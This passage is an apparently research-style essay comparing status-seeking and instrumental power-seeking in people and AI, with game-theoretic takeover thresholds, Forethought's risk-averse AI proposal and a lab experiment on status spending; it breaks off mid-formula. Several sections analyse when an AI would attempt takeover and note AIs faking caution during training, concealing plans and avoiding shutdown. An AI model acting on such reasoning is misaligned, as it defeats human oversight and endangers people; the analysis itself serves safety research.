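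An agreement to limit visible spending can help everyone when people both resent those above them and enjoy being ahead of those below, because each person's spending then hurts all the others. When people only resent those above them, the richest person envies nobody and so gains nothing from the agreement. Hopkins compares this person to a factory that pollutes a river and harms only those downstream. A government with a balanced budget could still make everyone better off, but it would have to tax the poor to compensate the rich.

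## Power as a means: the agent with another goal

An instrumental power-seeker collects resources because they help with almost any goal it might have. It can end up taking as much as an agent that wants to dominate, but it would stop under different conditions.

The best-known early version of the argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to play good chess. If more resources would help it play better, it should try to get them. By the same reasoning, it should copy itself, improve its algorithms and resist anyone who tries to give it another goal.

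In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, would make an agent more likely to achieve many different final goals, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file a tax return, which keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody has a drive to do it.

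Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restate the argument in an online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*. They compare an AI system to a driver who has to stop for fuel whatever the destination. In their account, the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. A superintelligence would have many strange preferences, and keeping people alive and free would not be the best way to satisfy any of them. Some of these preferences would be open-ended, so more resources would always help. It would therefore prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, and it would have reason to act quickly because people might build another one at any time. Such an agent would want to have no rivals, but only because rivals use up resources or get in its way.

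### How far would it go?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument runs several claims together: that power would help with many goals, that agents with those goals would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The third claim is much stronger than the other two, and it is the one needed to show that AI could bring about a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

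The usual answer is that AI systems may lack such scruples, since training can give them goals nobody intended. Thorstad agrees that this happens, but thinks the degree matters. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goals without threatening anyone. To be a threat, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the harm hardly counted. His opponents cite an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones, and another that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence,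 because a system can explain why a plan is wrong without being disposed to avoid it, and it gives up nothing by refusing a hypothetical plan.

His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. The best known is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. The right-hand room gives it the most later options, and shutting down gives it the fewest. For any set of rewards, assigned one to each state, at least as many of the possible arrangements favour the right-hand room as the left, and at least as many favour the left-hand room as shutting down. In this sense "most" goals favour keeping options open.

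Thorstad modifies the example by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them, counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One could object that a clever agent would see these states are much alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original conclusion about shutdown also loses its support.

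He also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by shuffling their goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Training an AI system is not much like shuffling its goals either.

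*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is the best reply to Thorstad, though it answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and concedes a good deal to it. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some, it is more likely than not to choose a position that allows everything another does and more. It is practically certain to choose that position if the extra possibilities let it shift at least a little probability from any outcome to any other.

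Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and which choice is better may then depend on what the agent wants. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can either rule out one of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or give one of its choice a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes (worth 1 each) and dreads the fourth (worth 0) gets 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. No ranking of the two options by power would therefore predict both agents' choices.

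Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is in a better position than almost any other, whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict behavior well if AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power, and poorly if, like people, they have many rivals and seeking power is risky. He doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, so Thorstad's point about training stands. But he adds that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

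Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 argument is Thorstad's main target, now says he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In a later essay he asks what would make seizing power worthwhile overall. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system, with about even odds of success. Whether the theft is worthwhile for her depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she would want the money if she had to live on the run, how much she minds stealing and how much she fears getting caught. If an AI system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it would be unlikely to fail and could probably find a way that didn't violate its scruples. Even a weak preference for having power might then be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

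In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random, and finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this line of reasoning leads to disempowering people, because removing other agents also removes the options that come from dealing with them.

These objections matter less for a pure status-seeker. One has to show that a chess-playing agent needs everyone else's resources to play well, but an agent that wants the largest possible share already has the goal of leaving others with nothing.

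### What a rival's loss is worth

Bostrom's examples of strange goals include calculating the digits of pi indefinitely and counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Suppose A has the first goal and holds 50 units, while B holds 30 and C holds 20. If each unit lets A calculate the same number of digits, only its own holdings matter to it. If A makes 10 units or takes them from B, it has 60. If it destroys 10 of B's, it still has 50. If everyone's holdings double, it has 100, and if everyone gains 10, it has 60.

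A now gains nothing from B's loss in itself. It welcomes growth that benefits everyone, including the equal gains that a share-seeker would give up units to prevent, and it would rather own 60 units out of 1,000 than 50 out of 50. It would never sacrifice its own units just to destroy someone else's, as a share-seeker with 90% of the total readily would.

B is still not safe. Taking 10 units and making 10 are equally good for A, so it does whichever is easier, and B's units may be the easiest to get. A always has a use for more units because there are always more digits of pi to compute. If the total stays at 100 and taking units is easy enough, A ends up with all of them.

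If A's goal is to count the sand, and 40 units are enough to do it, A already has what it needs. It can only use its remaining 10 units for recounts, which add less and less to its confidence in the answer, as with the agent that checked its 32 paperclips. Whether an instrumental power-seeker can be satiated depends on its final goal and on whether it can be sure it has reached that goal.

Tarsney makes a related point about power in general. Friends ordering a pizza might all be so deferential that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each would then have absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

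### When rivals can fight back

OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the hiders' walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the game began, mainly to keep the seekers from using them.

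A has the same kind of reason to weaken B and C if they might attack it. A common formula for the chance of winning a conflict is

x / (x + y),

where x is what one side holds and y is what the other side holds. If B and C would fight together, y is 50 and A's chance is 50/100. This is the same as its share of the total, s.

Suppose A wants to count the sand, and completing the count is worth 1. With probability q there will be a conflict before it finishes. If A wins it goes on counting, and if it loses it is destroyed. Its chance of completing the count is then

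1 − q(1 − s).

If conflict is certain, q is 1 and A's utility equals its share. If q is between 0 and 1, A ranks the five events in the same order, but the differences in utility between them are smaller. The table compares the two goals.

| Event | Pi: A's own holdings | Sand: chance of finishing, no threat | Sand: chance of finishing, 20% risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 1 | 0.900 |
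| A makes 10 | 60 | 1 | 0.909 |
| A takes 10 from B | 60 | 1 | 0.920 |
| A destroys 10 of B's | 50 | 1 | 0.911 |
| Everyone's holdings double | 100 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Everyone gains 10 | 60 | 1 | 0.892 |

Even a small chance of conflict can lead A to take all 50 of its rivals' units. Each unit A takes raises its chance of finishing by q/100, where q is the chance of conflict. If the effort or risk of taking a unit is as bad for A as a 0.0001 drop in its chance of finishing, A takes every unit when q is above 1% and none when q is lower.

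This assumes that A's behavior doesn't affect the chance of conflict, which is unlikely to be true if A is robbing its neighbours. If the chance starts at 20%, taking 10 units from B leaves A worse off if the theft raises the chance above 25%. A can also make itself safer by making peace. Halving the chance of conflict is worth as much to A as raising its share from 50% to 75%, and A would give B 10 units in return for any agreement that cut the chance below 16.7%.

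The sand-counter, whose goal is modest, is more like a share-seeker here than the greedy agent is. Suppose A wants digits of pi, and the winner of a conflict takes everything intact. A then has an x/T chance of ending up with T, so its expected holding is x, the same as it has now. If B loses 10 units, A's chance of winning goes up but the prize shrinks, and the two changes cancel out. The sand-counter has no use for the prize and wants only to survive a conflict, so it is better off when B is weaker.

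How conflicts are decided also affects which kind of status-seeker A resembles. If A expects to fight only B, which has 30 units, its chance of winning is 50/80 and depends only on the ratio of its holdings to B's. Raising both holdings to a power k before applying the formula makes a lead more decisive. A's chance rises from 62.5% when k is 1 to 73.5% when k is 2 and 99.4% when k is 10. When k is very large, whoever has more almost always wins, and A behaves like an agent that wants only first place.

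Once the threat has gone, A can go back to its sand, but it may be a long time before A is confident of that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prevent people from ever building another one. They expect the same of a group of superintelligences that has agreed to divide things up, since its members wouldn't want to divide them again with newcomers. If A removes the threat by taking everything, B and C are no better off than if A were a share-seeker.

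### Wealth and marriage

People can also care about relative wealth because of what it brings them. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite built a model of this in 1992, and *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (Postlewaite 1997) uses it to argue for a way of studying status. The people in the model care only about what they and their children consume. But couples share what they have, so a richer partner is a better one, and the richest men marry the richest women. Saving therefore also helps people win a richer partner. An observer who ignored the marriages would think these people cared about rank for its own sake.

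Suppose that A, B and C are looking for partners, and that the three available partners hold 40, 25 and 10 units. A gets the richest, B the next and C the poorest. C wants only to consume more, but if it destroys 11 of B's units, it moves up to second place and its household has 45 units instead of 30. A already has the best match and gains nothing from a wider lead. The partners' wealth determines how much each place is worth, so if each partner held 25 units, nobody would have a reason to care about rank. The marriage market therefore makes people act as if they had rank utility, whereas the threat of conflict made A act like a share-seeker.

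The model can also produce a society in which wealth doesn't bring rank. Men inherit their rank, and the highest-ranked men marry the richest women. If a couple breaks this rule, their sons fall to the lowest rank and marry poorer women. This gives a rich woman who would prefer a rich man of low rank a reason to refuse him, because she cares about her children's consumption. Under some conditions this arrangement sustains itself. People then save less, because wealth doesn't improve their sons' prospects. A society in which wealth does bring rank can therefore grow richer than this one, even if both have the same tastes and starting resources.

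Postlewaite accepts that people may have evolved to want rank. High-ranking males in many species get more food and mates, so a taste for rank could be inherited like a taste for sweet things. His objection is that an economist who may add any desire to the utility function can explain any behavior, and so predicts nothing. It is also hard to say exactly what people would have inherited, since evolution might have given them a concern for strength but hardly one for university degrees.

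If people desire rank for the prizes attached to it, the desire should grow and shrink with those prizes. In *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth Into Economic Models*, Postlewaite, Mailath and Cole extended this idea to work and to showy spending, which can attract a partner who has no other way of knowing how rich someone is. Postlewaite predicted that people should spend more on cars in large communities than in small ones, where everyone already knows who is rich, and more when potential partners differ more in wealth. He also predicted that if people work mainly for rank, an income tax that leaves the ranking unchanged should hardly discourage them. He offered these predictions as illustrations and had not tested them.

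In his view, writing rank directly into the utility function is a shorthand that works only while the link between rank and its rewards stays the same. This is a good argument about how to make predictions, but it doesn't show that nobody wants rank for its own sake.

### Telling the two motives apart

The most direct test is to remove whatever makes standing useful and see whether the agent still cares about it. If B and C disarm for good, the sand-counter loses interest in its share, while a terminal share-seeker still wants a larger one and can now take B's and C's units more easily. Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler did something similar when they paid some of their students without regard to rank. Among these students, those in last place still took more lottery-like risks than the leaders.

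A desire that survives this test may still have begun as a means to something else. Postlewaite suggests that parents might teach their children to want to be richer than others because it will help them marry well. The children then want it for its own sake, and would go on wanting it even if it no longer helped them marry well. The test shows what they want now, however they came to want it.

The test can also make an agent look as if it wants superiority for its own sake when it is only guarding against a threat it expects to return. A capable AI system might also recognise the test and act modestly until it was over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to avoid anything that would lead people to shut it down.

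Offering the agent a trade gives a clearer answer. Faced with a 20% chance of conflict, the sand-counter would give up all 10 of its spare units to guarantee peace. A share-seeker with a share of s would give up nothing. If it fights, it has a probability s of being the only one left, with a share of 1, so its expected share is still s.

Another possible test is whether hidden power is as good for the agent as recognised power. Somebody who wants admiration gets none from a fortune that nobody knows about, but an agent that wants to count sand can do it as fast with a secret data centre as with a famous one. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would conceal what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

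Some agents need an audience for purely practical reasons. Hidden wealth would not help rich people who buy showy things to attract a partner. If A hoped to prevent a war, it would want B and C to know its strength, because a secret weapon deters nobody. If it planned to start one, it would want them to underestimate its strength. And not every terminal status-seeker needs to be recognised. First-place, share and margin utility all depend on what agents hold, not on what anyone believes, so an agent with any of these would be content to dominate in secret.

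The test therefore works only when other people's beliefs can't affect what the agent gets or how safe it is. If the agent will still give something up to be seen, it wants recognition for its own sake. If it won't, it may be seeking power as a means to another goal, or it may want the largest share of everything without caring whether anyone knows.

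## A takeover gamble offered to each agent

An agent that would gain from owning everything may still not try to seize it, because it could lose what it already has if the attempt fails. Its takeover threshold is the lowest chance of success at which it prefers an attempt to keeping what it has. For some status-seekers, the threshold depends heavily on whether they are already first.

### A few hundred dollars or everything

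In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. A system that turned out to have the wrong goals might then prefer a modest sum it could count on to a risky rebellion. They recommend the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly the value of extra money fades. The ceiling is 1. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $100 is worth 0.63 to the AI, $394 is worth 0.98 and $1,000 is worth 0.99995. Everything else in the universe adds less than 0.02 to the value of the first $394.

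Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is then 0.5, however large the prize. If the AI cooperates, people promise to pay it x dollars, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true when x is above ln(51)/0.01, or about $393.18. A promise of $394 is therefore enough. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want 98% of the universe at the same odds.

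If P is the chance of being paid and Q is the chance of a successful rebellion, the AI must be offered at least ln(P/(P − Q))/α not to rebel. This amount grows without limit as Q approaches P, and once Q reaches P, no payment is enough. Forethought accepts that the argument fails for an AI powerful enough to be almost sure of winning, and hopes that less powerful ones will come first.

The value of α matters less than one might expect. If it is 10,000 times smaller, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles for $1,000, but $3.94 million is still enough for it to turn down a 50% chance of everything. If α is too large, above about 0.07, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

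### One gamble for every agent

To compare this agent with the status-seekers, leave the payment out and let each agent stake what it already holds. Two holders own everything there is, and their holdings add up to 1. If one attacks, the winner takes whatever is left and the loser gets nothing. The fight destroys half of everything whoever wins, so the winner ends up with 0.5. The takeover threshold is

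(utility now − utility after losing) / (utility after winning − utility after losing).

The three utilities in the table are for an agent that holds 0.4.

| What the agent values | Now | After winning | After losing | Threshold if it holds 0.4 | Threshold if it holds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, every unit equally | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | never attacks |
| Resources, with utility 1 − e^(−10w) | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.99 | never attacks |
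| Share | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Margin, as a difference | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| First place | 0 | 1 | 0 | any chance above zero | never attacks if its lead is secure |

An agent that values every unit of its own holdings equally can gain only 0.1 by winning and would lose 0.4 by losing, so it needs odds of four to one in its favor. If it holds 0.6, winning would make it poorer. The next row shows the risk-averse agent from the rebellion example, in a world worth $1,000 in total. It already has almost all the utility it could have, so it attacks only if it is nearly certain to win. In a richer world, its threshold would be even closer to 1.

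The share-seeker ignores the destruction, even if the fight would destroy 99% of everything, because the winner owns 100% of what is left. Its threshold for attacking is its present share. With a share of 0.6, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 60%, although winning would leave it with a sixth less than it has now.

For the margin-seeker, destruction makes both victory and defeat smaller. If the fight destroyed nothing, the winner would lead by 1 and the loser would trail by 1. Because the fight destroys half, those margins shrink to 0.5. An agent that holds 0.4 already trails by 0.2, so losing lowers its margin by only 0.3, while winning raises it by 0.7. An agent that holds 0.6 leads by 0.2, so losing lowers its margin by 0.7 and winning raises it by only 0.3. The destruction therefore makes the trailing agent more willing to fight and the leading agent less willing.

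The agent that wants only first place has nothing to lose while it is second, so it accepts any gamble that could make it first. Gambling can't improve its position once it is sure it leads, but if it is only 97.7% sure, it will attack when its chance of victory is higher than that. No other agent in the table is as reckless in second place, although the two that value resources are just as cautious in first. Any agent that cares only about rank behaves the same way here, because with two holders there are only two ranks.

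If the margin is measured as a ratio, the leading agent is no longer cautious. Ruining the rival makes the ratio infinite, so either agent attacks at any chance of success above zero. Even if the loser kept 0.01 of the remaining 0.5, the thresholds would be only 1.3% for the holder of 0.4 and 3.0% for the holder of 0.6.

### More destruction, or none

The figure of one-half is arbitrary, so the next table gives the thresholds when the fight destroys nothing, half or three-quarters of everything.

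| What the agent values | Holds 0.4: nothing | half | three-quarters | Holds 0.6: nothing | half | three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, equally | 0.4 | 0.8 | never | 0.6 | never | never |
| Resources, 1 − e^(−10w) | 0.98 | 0.99 | never | 0.998 | never | never |
| Share | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| First place | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | never | never | never |

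When the fight destroys nothing, an agent that values every unit of resources equally, one that values its share and one that values its margin all have the same threshold for taking the gamble. This is because their goals are equivalent when the total is fixed and there is only one rival. The more the fight destroys, the more their thresholds differ.

If the fight destroys more than four-fifths of everything, the trailing margin-seeker attacks even when it is certain to lose. Suppose only 0.1 survives. Losing leaves the agent with nothing and its rival with 0.1, so the agent trails by 0.1 instead of 0.2, which is better by its own measure. If a fight destroys half of everything, a margin-seeker that starts with less than a quarter also attacks despite certain defeat, because it already trails by more than it would after losing.

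Now suppose that both holders want the same kind of thing and agree about the odds. If they value resources equally and the fight would destroy half, the holder of 0.4 attacks when its chance of winning is above 80%, and the holder of 0.6 never does. At all other odds, neither attacks. If both want a larger share, the holder of 0.4 attacks when its chance is above 40%, and the holder of 0.6 attacks when the other's chance is below 40%, so one of them wants to fight unless the odds are exactly 40 to 60. The same is true if both want a larger margin, except that the dividing line is a 30% chance for the holder of 0.4. If both want first place, the one in second place always wants to fight.

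When two agents care only about how they compare with each other, one's gain in standing is the other's loss, so no fight can leave both worse off. The prospect of mutual ruin therefore can't deter both of them, though it can deter agents that want resources.

### Three holders

In the running example, A holds 50 units, B 30 and C 20. Suppose a fight would leave one of them with 50 units and the other two with nothing.

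| What the agent values | A's threshold | B's threshold | C's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, equally | never attacks | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Resources, 1 − e^(−0.1w) | never attacks | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Margin | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First place | never attacks | above 0 | above 0 |

Adding a third holder preserves most of the pattern. Share-seekers' thresholds still add up to 1, so one of them wants to fight unless the odds match their shares exactly. Margin-seekers' thresholds add up to 1.2, so peace is possible at some odds. For example, none of them would attack if the chances of winning were 60% for A, 25% for B and 15% for C. Each margin-seeker measures its lead only against its best rival, so with three holders one agent's gain no longer has to equal another's loss.

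An agent that also cares about the lower places can behave more strangely. Suppose C values place p at 1/p, so that third place is worth 0.33. If C loses the fight, it ties with the other loser at place 2.5, which is worth 0.4. C therefore prefers a fight it is sure to lose to no fight, because the fight will ruin one of the two agents above it.

### Would risk aversion restrain a status-seeker?

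Forethought's proposal works because a small sum gives the AI something worth keeping. In the two-holder fight that destroys half of everything, the risk-averse agent refuses an even chance of victory once it holds 7% of the total. An agent that values each unit of resources equally refuses only once it holds 25%, and one that seeks share or margin only once it holds 50%. If the world's total wealth were $100 trillion, a share-seeker with $394 would attack at any chance of victory above about four in a trillion.

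Training might change what such an agent wants. A share-seeker with little money would take a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $40, because both sums are so small compared with the total that each dollar is worth almost exactly as much to it as the last. A margin-seeker would make the same choice. Training that rewards choosing the $40 therefore works against both desires.

Forethought conjectures that this kind of training shapes an AI's terminal values. Its example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, values each one equally, knows how many a dollar will buy and acts accordingly. Such an AI must value every dollar equally too, so training it to be risk-averse about money has to change its values, its beliefs or its rationality. Changed values seem the most likely result, because false beliefs or irrational choices would make the AI perform badly in the rest of its training.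 If that is right, the training should also weaken a pure desire for share or margin.

The argument is weaker for an agent that cares only about being first. Such an agent is indifferent between $40 and a coin toss for $100, unless the money would change its place, so it can learn to choose the $40 every time without wanting first place any less.

A mixture of motives causes the same trouble. Suppose an AI's utility is

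1 − e^(−0.01w), plus 1 if it is first.

When the AI chooses between small sums, the second term stays the same, so the AI makes exactly the choices that the training rewards, without pretending. In the original rebellion example, cooperating for a promised payment of $394 is still worth 0.5 to it, but victory is now worth 2, so it rebels if its chance of winning is above 25%. A promised payment of a million dollars would raise that threshold only to 25.5%.

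A desire for share can go undetected in the same way, because a $100 prize barely changes an agent's share of the world. Forethought raises a similar worry about training AIs to be risk-averse about points, a score that the developers control. Such an AI might also care about paperclips and rebel to get them. Money is meant to avoid this problem because it can buy almost anything an AI might want. But a few dollars can't buy part of first place the way they can buy a few paperclips.

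The training would be more useful if the AI learned to be risk-averse about standing itself. If an agent with 0.4 applied the curve 1 − e^(−10s) to its share s, its threshold in the two-holder fight would rise from 0.4 to 0.98. Applying the same curve to its lead would raise a margin-seeker's threshold from 0.3 to 0.95. (The margin-seeker would still choose certain defeat in a fight that destroyed more than four-fifths of everything, because no attitude to risk makes trailing by 0.2 better than trailing by 0.1.)

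No curve can do this for first-place utility, because it has only two values and so no middle value to move closer to the top. Forethought notes that one of its proposed training methods has the same limit. If a task can end with only two possible rewards, every agent maximises its chance of the better one, whatever its attitude to risk.

Risk aversion about standing could also give an agent a reason to attack. Its rivals are unpredictable, so leaving them alone is also a gamble, and taking control would end the uncertainty. Forethought considers this problem for an AI that wants paperclips and finds that it hardly matters. In its example, however unpredictable the future is, the payment needed rises only from enough for 392.95 paperclips to enough for 393.18, because each extra paperclip makes every bad outcome slightly less bad. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that fears falling behind,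 since a few hundred dollars would not noticeably improve its standing in any outcome.

### Does the training generalise?

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, even if it cares only about money. They have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution it learns carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then offered it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes, up to 98 orders of magnitude away from the training stakes. A suitably risk-averse agent would choose the option called "Cooperate".

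The model chose the right option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training on worked examples. Training instead on pairs of better and worse answers raised the rate to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. The researchers found similar effects in four other models. The improvement is large, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that picks the wrong option three times in ten is not a reliable safeguard.

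Describing the desired character may work better than giving examples. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the formula for utility, and trained four models to behave as if they always had these statements in front of them. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. With α at 0.01, the correct choice is the gamble with the smaller prize, because at these stakes utility depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything.

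Further tests changed the form of the questions, for example by burying the decision in a larger task or making the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on examples. On the two Gemma models, training on examples worked as well as training on character, or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing gambles it should have accepted in every question that tested for exactly the right degree of caution.

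Two of the results bear on standing, though neither experiment included a model trained to want it. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved and to another person's money, so it is doubtful that it would automatically extend to rank or share. In questionnaires, the models' stated inclination to seek power changed only modestly and their inclination to seek wealth hardly changed, even where the training had clearly made them more risk-averse. The training seems to have changed how they gamble more than what they say they want. It also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

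A capable AI could also fake caution. Forethought concedes that an AI that already highly values vast resources, and understands that it is being trained, might choose the safe gambles until its developers released it. The hope is to instil risk aversion before an AI can form such a plan. There is some reason to think this can be quick, since GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from one pass through 32 examples. But an AI that wants first place as well as money would not need to fake caution while the stakes are small.

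A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that a risk-averse AI would rebel only when it was almost sure to win, so people would lose the warning that a failed attempt gives. The reply was that such an AI could be paid to reveal its true goals, which would serve as a warning without the damage. An agent in second place that wants only to be first may not give an early warning either. Its threshold of zero means that it will accept any chance of winning, however small, but this applies only to a single chance, taken now or never. If it has a 10% chance today and expects a 60% chance next year, it will wait.

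## What form human status motives take, and what a brain-like AI would copy

In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the desire for status from the desire for what status brings by selling people something whose only use was comparison with others.

### The Essex experiment

In an experiment at a University of Essex laboratory, 224 people worked in groups of four that stayed the same for 15 rounds. In each round, participants had a minute to drag sliders to the middle of their scales, and earned a token worth 50 pence for each one they got right. They could then spend tokens on "decals", pictures of the laboratory's logo, at one token each. The decals had no cash value and vanished at the end of the round, but until then a table showed everyone in the group how many the others had bought.

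In half of the sessions the table showed no names, so people could compare themselves with others but couldn't tell who had bought what. In the other half it showed computer-generated usernames. From round 11, participants could also revise their purchase after seeing everyone else's. The computer carried out only one of the four revisions, chosen at random, so each person could decide knowing that the others' purchases would stay the same if their own revision was chosen. At the end, the computer picked one of the 15 rounds and paid people for the tokens they had kept in it.

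In a typical round among the first ten, almost two-thirds of participants bought nothing. When the table was anonymous, buyers spent 9 or 10 tokens at first and 6 or 7 by the end, but when it showed usernames, they kept spending between 9 and 12.

### Seven models of comparison

Freer and colleagues assume that a person's utility is the money they keep plus a value that depends on their own decals and those of their three peers. They compare seven versions of that value.

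| Model | What people care about | Prediction once they know the others' purchases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | their own decals minus a multiple of the peers' average | every purchase is equally good | nothing to test |
| Conformity | being close to the average | buy a little less than the average, so purchases shrink and converge | purchases stayed spread out |
| Rank | their place in the order | buy one more than the person they want to beat | true of about a third of purchases |
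| Envy and pride, average | the gap from the average, with more weight when behind | match the average | purchases stayed spread out |
| Envy and pride, each peer | the gap from each peer, with more weight when behind | buy more when the peers are further apart | people bought less |
| The same toward the average, with diminishing sensitivity | the gap from the average, with each further unit mattering less | buy nothing, or at least the average | about half of buyers bought less than the average |
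| The same toward each peer, with diminishing sensitivity | the gap from each peer, with each further unit mattering less | follow the average, and buy less when the peers are further apart | the best fit |

The list doesn't include share utility or a margin over the best rival, so the experiment can't show whether people want either.

Caring about gaps can look a lot like caring about rank. Suppose someone values one more decal at 1.5 tokens when they compare themselves with a peer who is ahead, and at 0.6 tokens when the peer is behind. The fifth model averages these values over the three peers, so the decal is worth 1.2 tokens with two peers ahead and 0.9 with one ahead. Since a decal costs one token, this person keeps buying until only one peer is ahead, and an observer would think they were aiming for second place.

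### How strong is the case against rank?

Someone who cares only about rank should never buy more decals than it takes to get a given place. Of 418 final purchases in the last five rounds, 141 exceeded the next lower purchase by exactly one. (The separate counts for the anonymous and named sessions total only 133, but the share is about a third either way.) The number was 136 before participants saw the others' purchases and could revise their own, so seeing them made almost no difference to the count.

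A person who wants a certain place has reason to buy a few spare decals in the first choice, because they have to guess what the others will buy. In the revision there is nothing left to guess, so spare decals are a waste. But the waste stayed the same in 370 cases, grew in 28 and shrank in only 20.

This counts against rank, though the incentive to save was tiny. Each revision had a one-in-four chance of taking effect, and each round had a one-in-15 chance of counting for pay, so giving up a needless decal was worth 50/60 of a penny on average. Someone who wanted second place and already had it might not have bothered to give up the extra decal.

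### Following the others

To choose among the other models, Freer and colleagues regressed 410 final purchases on the person's earnings, the peers' average and a measure of dispersion, L. They left out people who had bought nothing or spent everything. L is the number of decals bought by peers ahead of that person, divided by three. When the peers' average was higher by one decal, people bought 1.44 more. When L was higher by one and the average was the same, they bought 1.53 fewer. Earnings made no real difference.

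For example, suppose someone first bought 10 decals while their peers bought 4, 8 and 12, so that the peers' average is 8 and L is 4. If the peers had instead bought 2, 8 and 14, their average would still be 8 but L would be 4.67, and the regression predicts a purchase about one decal smaller. Of the seven models, only the last predicts this. In that model, people have less reason to chase a peer who pulls further ahead and less to fear from one who falls further behind.

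L is a flawed measure, however, because it depends on a person's own first purchase. With peers at 4, 8 and 12, L is 0 for a person who first bought 13 and 8 for a person who first bought 3. Most people kept their first purchase, so those who bought more would tend to have a lower L even if nobody cared how far apart their peers were.

As a check, Freer and colleagues looked only at the 63 purchases that people had actively changed, and measured dispersion without using the person's own choice. The effect of the average fell to about 0.75 but remained significant. The effect of dispersion was still negative but only marginally significant. So there is good evidence that people follow their peers, but much weaker evidence that they respond to dispersion, the feature that distinguishes the winning model.

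### A ceiling on pride

The winning model borrows its curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In the version that Freer and colleagues use, being ahead of a peer by x is worth

1 − e^(−ax),

and being behind by x is worth

−1 + e^(−bx),

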